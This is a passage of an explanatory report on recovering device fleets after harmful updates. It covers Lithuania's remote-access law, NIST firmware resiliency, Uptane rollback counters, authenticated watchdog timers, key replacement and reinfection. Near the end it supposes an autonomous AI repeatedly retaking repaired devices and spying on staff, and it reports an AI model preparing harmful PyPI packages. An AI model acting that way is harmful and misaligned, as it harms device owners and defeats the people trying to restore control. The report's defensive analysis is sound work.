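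Some European companies object to the cost. The heads of 17 telecom operators warned that replacing equipment could use up the money for new mobile networks and disrupt service, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026). A study commissioned by a council that represents Dutch companies trading with China estimated first-year losses for Dutch businesses at between 290 million and 2.2 billion euros, according to Xinhua's *EU cybersecurity revision could cost the Netherlands up to 2.2 bln euros* (2026). According to the study, having fewer suppliers could also raise prices and reduce innovation. It could also make each remaining update channel reach more equipment, unless several makers share the business that the excluded ones lose.

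### Lithuania's limit on remote access

Lithuania restricts Chinese equipment makers' remote access without banning their equipment. In November 2024 its parliament voted 79 to 1, with six abstentions, to block Chinese companies from remotely accessing the control systems of solar farms, wind farms and batteries larger than 100 kilowatts (LRT, *Lithuania passes law to block Chinese access to solar and wind farm*, 2024). The country then had more than 1,000 solar and wind farms above that size, only some of which used Chinese control systems. The law has applied to new sites since May 2025 and to existing ones since May 2026.

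Under Lithuanian law, companies from countries considered a threat may not remotely change a site's power output or turn its equipment on or off, according to ESMC's *Lithuanian Parliament bans remote access of companies from China*. ESMC represents European solar manufacturers, which benefit from such limits. pv Europe's *Lithuania takes the lead on cybersecurity in solar* adds that the law restricts a maker's access for updates and maintenance only when no third party is involved. A Chinese company can therefore still write a security fix, but a third party has to give it access.

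This arrangement does more than a sales ban to reconcile the duty to provide updates with the wish to limit foreign control. It amounts to operator approval, although the law requires it only for makers from certain countries. Its value depends on what the third party checks and how many sites that party serves. If one service company handled access for most of the country's solar farms, that company would become a new control point.

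The same approach is harder to apply to homes, whose inverters are far below Lithuania's 100-kilowatt limit. A large plant has room for a firewall or a separate controller between its inverters and the internet. An expert interviewed by PV Tech compared a home inverter to a whole plant squeezed into a shoebox, and said it was much harder to see how anyone could add protections to it.

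## Regaining control of devices after a bad update

Dividing control makes a harmful update less likely to reach a whole fleet, but one may still get through. Devices normally receive repairs through the same software that the update may have damaged. If a bad update breaks a thermostat's network connection or the program that installs updates, the company can't fix the thermostat by publishing another update.

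A maker can be very good at preventing bad updates and still have no way to undo one remotely. Remote recovery depends mostly on choices the maker made before selling the device, especially about which parts of the software an update can never change.

### Protection, detection and recovery

In *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a draft written for NIST, Regenscheid (2017) separates three aims. Protection prevents changes to firmware except through approved updates. Detection finds damaged or altered firmware, ideally before the device runs it. Recovery restores a good version. The draft covers personal computers, servers and network equipment, but Regenscheid says the principles should apply to other devices too. The final version (Regenscheid, 2018) has the same three aims.

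All three jobs depend on what the draft calls a root of trust, a part whose misbehaviour nothing else on the device could detect. For recovery, this can be a small start-up program. The maker can put it in memory that nobody can rewrite, so that no update can damage it, but then any flaw in it is permanent. Letting updates change the program makes flaws repairable, but an intruder may find a way to change it too.

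The start-up program also needs a good version to restore. Some computers keep one on a second memory chip or in a hidden part of the drive, and others have to download it. Restoring from a stored copy is usually faster and works without a network, but many small devices lack the space for one. Regenscheid recommends supporting both methods.

If the maker never replaces the stored backup copy of a device's firmware, a ten-year-old device will fall back on a version with ten years of known flaws. If every update replaces the copy immediately, a bad update will overwrite the backup as well as the firmware in use. One compromise is to replace the copy only after the new version has worked normally for a few weeks, although an update designed to stay dormant for longer than that would defeat this.

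Recovery can start automatically or wait for a person. Automatic recovery is faster when an attack hits many devices at once. A person can first save the damaged firmware, which may be the best evidence of how the attacker got in. Either way, restoring a version the attacker has already exploited may lead to what Regenscheid calls an "attack/recovery cycle".

### Why returning to an old version can be dangerous

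A maker can respond to a faulty update with a rollback, which returns the device to an earlier version. This fails if the device rejects every older version to stop intruders from reintroducing known flaws, because the block also applies to the maker.

Uptane limits which older versions a car can reinstall by attaching a number, called a release counter, to each file. A car's computer rejects a file whose counter is lower than the installed file's, but accepts one with an equal counter. Suppose versions 11 and 12 of a car's software both have counter 5, and version 13, which repairs a serious flaw, has counter 6. A car with version 12 can go back to version 11, but a car with version 13 can't go back to either.

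If version 13 turns out to be faulty, the carmaker can use its offline keys to give version 12 a counter of 6. Cars will then accept version 12, which still has the flaw that version 13 repaired. An intruder who controls only the director, the server that selects updates for each car, cannot raise the counter. A carmaker could avoid this step by giving every version the same counter, but Uptane advises against it because the intruder could then install any earlier version.

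Regenscheid's draft mentions another approach, in which the device allows rollback only if someone is physically present, for example to press a button. Malware cannot press a button, so this works well for a computer on a desk. But it is much too slow for a million thermostats, and anyone who can touch a device could misuse the rollback.

### A timer that only the owner's server can extend

A protected start-up program runs only when the device restarts, and malware that controls the device can prevent a restart. Many devices have a watchdog timer that restarts them if their software stops responding. Working software avoids this restart by resetting the timer regularly, but malware can reset it too.

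Xu, Huber and colleagues, in *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*, proposed an authenticated watchdog timer in 2019. Most of them worked at Microsoft, and the others were interns there. Only a signed message from the owner's server can extend this timer. Their system, called CIDER, works in four steps:

1. After a restart, the start-up program runs before anything else. It checks that the server has approved the installed firmware, locks its own code against changes until the next restart, and starts the timer.
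2. The ordinary firmware takes over. Before the timer runs out, it gets a fresh random number from the timer and sends it to the server with signed evidence of which firmware the device started.
3. If that firmware is still on the approved list, the server signs a message containing the random number and an extension, such as one day. The timer checks the signature and the number, so malware can't reuse an old message.
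4. If no valid message arrives, the timer restarts the device. Without a current approval, the start-up program runs a separate recovery program, which gets an approval or new firmware from the server.

The firmware can fetch its next approval in advance, so a normal restart doesn't have to wait for the network. But malware that holds such an approval can survive one more restart. If the timer has a day left when the server stops signing, and the restart resets it to one day, a compromised device could keep running for two days.

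Huber, Hristozov and colleagues (2020) adapted the idea to cheaper devices in *The Lazarus Effect*. Their system, Lazarus, needs no separate timer chip because its timer runs in software in a protected area of the main processor. Lazarus also tries to stop malware from permanently disabling the device. For example, it limits how often the firmware can write to flash memory, which wears out, and blocks sleep modes that would stop the timer.

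### What the prototypes cost

Xu and colleagues built CIDER on three circuit boards, and Huber and colleagues built Lazarus on one. The slowdown in the table is for a device that contacts the server every minute, which both groups considered far more often than necessary.

| Prototype | Extra start-up time, normally | Extra start-up time when installing new firmware | Slowdown while running |
|---|---|---|---|
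| CIDER on a $240 board | 0.27 seconds | 14.6 seconds | 0.28% |
| CIDER on a $35 board | 0.48 seconds | 19.5 seconds | 0.32% |
| CIDER on a $15 board | 4.34 seconds | 30.2 seconds | 0.64% |
| Lazarus on a low-cost chip | 1.4 seconds | 15.7 seconds | 0.80% |

With one message a day, the Lazarus slowdown falls to about 0.001 percent. Lazarus takes up about 14 percent of its chip's flash memory. CIDER's separate timer used a chip that cost less than $3 in bulk, and Xu and colleagues thought other parts could bring this below $1. The firmware updates in these tests were only 4 kilobytes for CIDER and 58 kilobytes for Lazarus, so real updates would often take longer.

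These costs are low enough for many products, but makers generally have to plan for the system before they sell the device. On one board, for example, Xu and colleagues had to solder a wire so that a restart would also unlock the storage. Both papers support the security of their designs mainly with analysis, which is weaker evidence than tests in which skilled outsiders try to defeat the designs.

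### How the timer moves trust to the server

Xu and colleagues define the server's power as the ability to choose any code and force the device to run it within a limited time. That power makes recovery possible, but an intruder who took over the server and its signing key would have it too. The intruder could make the whole fleet restart and wait for approval just by refusing to sign. Both papers assume the server is secure and leave its protection to others.

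The timer is therefore most useful against an attacker who has entered the devices but not the maker's systems. It would not help against an update like SolarWinds', because the server would list the altered version as approved. A maker can reduce this danger by keeping the recovery server separate from its ordinary update system and by having devices accept only recovery firmware signed with several offline keys.

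Someone also has to notice the attack, since neither system is designed to detect one. Malware that exists only in a device's working memory leaves the stored firmware unchanged, so the device can still show that it started with approved firmware. The server may keep extending the timer until a person tells it to stop.

Losing the connection to the server is another risk. An air-quality sensor does little without a network, so it can wait for the connection to return. For a lift, Xu and colleagues suggest a "safe mode", a protected copy of simpler firmware that keeps the lift running with the network off. They expect most interruptions to be short, citing the security company Symantec's finding that fewer than 1 percent of network-flooding attacks in late 2015 lasted more than a day. That figure is old, and an attacker trying to prevent recovery would have more reason than most to continue.

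### Replacing keys after a theft

Clean firmware does not stay clean for long if the attacker can still sign updates. Uptane's advice depends on which keys the attacker has:

- If an intruder has taken the director's online keys, the carmaker uses the root role's offline keys to replace them. Computers that perform full verification can learn the new keys over the air. Uptane still recommends a dealer visit for every car, so that a mechanic can inspect it for safety and install new keys on the computers that perform only partial verification.
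- If a supplier has lost a key, only cars with that supplier's software need the visit.
- If the carmaker has lost the keys that approve software for every car, it replaces them, restores its list of approved files from an offline backup, and has all the cars updated by hand.

Uptane favors in-person repair because a compromised computer may falsely report that it has installed an update. Without special security hardware, the carmaker cannot easily tell whether a remote repair worked. Even cars that can replace keys remotely may be slow to do so, because they check the image repository for new root metadata only when they have an update to install. Uptane's solution is to trigger this check with a dummy update that changes only a version number.

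Visiting a device does not help if its old key is in memory that nobody can rewrite. The owner then has to keep trusting a stolen key, disconnect the device from the network or replace it. Regenscheid notes in the draft that replaceable keys have a weakness too, since an intruder may tamper with them. Regenscheid encourages makers that use permanent keys to design devices that can withstand the disclosure of a signing key. A signing threshold might achieve this.

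### Technicians, spare parts and manual operation

Technicians must visit devices that cannot recover remotely, so the number of technicians limits how quickly those devices can be fixed. Suppose the company with a million thermostats has 50 technicians who can each visit eight homes a day, for a total of 400 homes a day. The work would take 25 working days if 1 percent of the thermostats need a visit, and 2,500 working days, or about ten years, if all of them do.

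Some owners can do the work themselves, as many of CrowdStrike's customers did with their crashed computers. Spare parts may be scarcer than technicians. If the company can get only 200 replacement thermostats a day, replacing 10,000 takes 50 days however many technicians it hires. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 modems in about five weeks, but a maker of specialized industrial controllers is unlikely to have that many replacements in stock. Makers that share a compromised supplier may also need the same parts at the same time.

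Until the repairs are finished, people may have to run the equipment by hand, though some newer machines cannot run at all without working firmware. Manual operation is easy with a thermostat whose dial still works, but hard for a company that runs 30 unstaffed sites from one control room. Keeping one person at a site around the clock takes at least 4.2 full-time workers (168 hours a week divided by 40), or 126 for all 30 sites. The people who know the equipment well enough to run it by hand are often also needed to repair it.

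Industrial controllers also need the right settings for the motors and valves they control, so clean firmware alone may not get a plant running. NIST's *OT Backup Quick Start Guide* (2026) advises operators to make backups regularly and test them. A backup that nobody has tried to restore may be incomplete, and a plant that discovers this during an attack has no easy alternative. NIST's *NCCoE Two-Pager Now Available* warns that a failed backup can lead to long stoppages, financial losses and safety incidents.

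### Recovery while an attacker keeps acting

An accidental fault usually stays the same while people fix it. CrowdStrike's faulty file, for example, did nothing to prevent its removal. But an attacker can respond to the repairs, as Viasat's attacker did by disconnecting modems again.

Reinfection can stop a recovery well before it reaches the whole fleet. Suppose technicians repair 400 devices a day, and an attacker retakes 5 percent of the repaired devices each day. Once 8,000 devices are repaired, the attacker retakes 400 a day, as many as the technicians repair, so the total stays at 8,000 even if the fleet has a million devices. Doubling the number of technicians would raise the limit only to 16,000, whereas closing the flaw the attacker uses would remove it.

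Xu and colleagues recognize that a restart may remove malware, but the attacker can return through the same flaw until the owner fixes it. In the worst case, the attacker might reinfect the recovery program each time it connects to the server. The owner would then need internet providers to block the attacker's messages while the devices download the fix.

An autonomous AI could be especially persistent because it could watch thousands of devices at once and retake each one soon after it was repaired. If it still had access to the maker's network, it could also read the staff's messages and learn their plans. There is little evidence that AI systems would do this. Claude Mythos 5 was preparing another harmful package when its session on PyPI ended, but no AI is publicly known to have resisted efforts to recover a fleet of devices.

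After an attack, a device maker has to secure its own systems before it sends a repair, because an intruder in the build system could alter the repair too. After the SolarWinds attack, some federal agencies needed more than three months to confirm that the intruder had left their networks. A maker can save time by preparing a clean build system in advance and keeping it offline. Uptane also recommends keeping an offline copy of every approved file and of the database that records what each car contains.

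The authenticated timer has an advantage against a persistent attacker because defenders don't have to predict the attacker's next move. Malware can keep control of a device's ordinary firmware, but it cannot forge the server signature needed to delay the restart, so the device will eventually restart. The same is true of an AI, unless it has taken over the server or can break the signature scheme.
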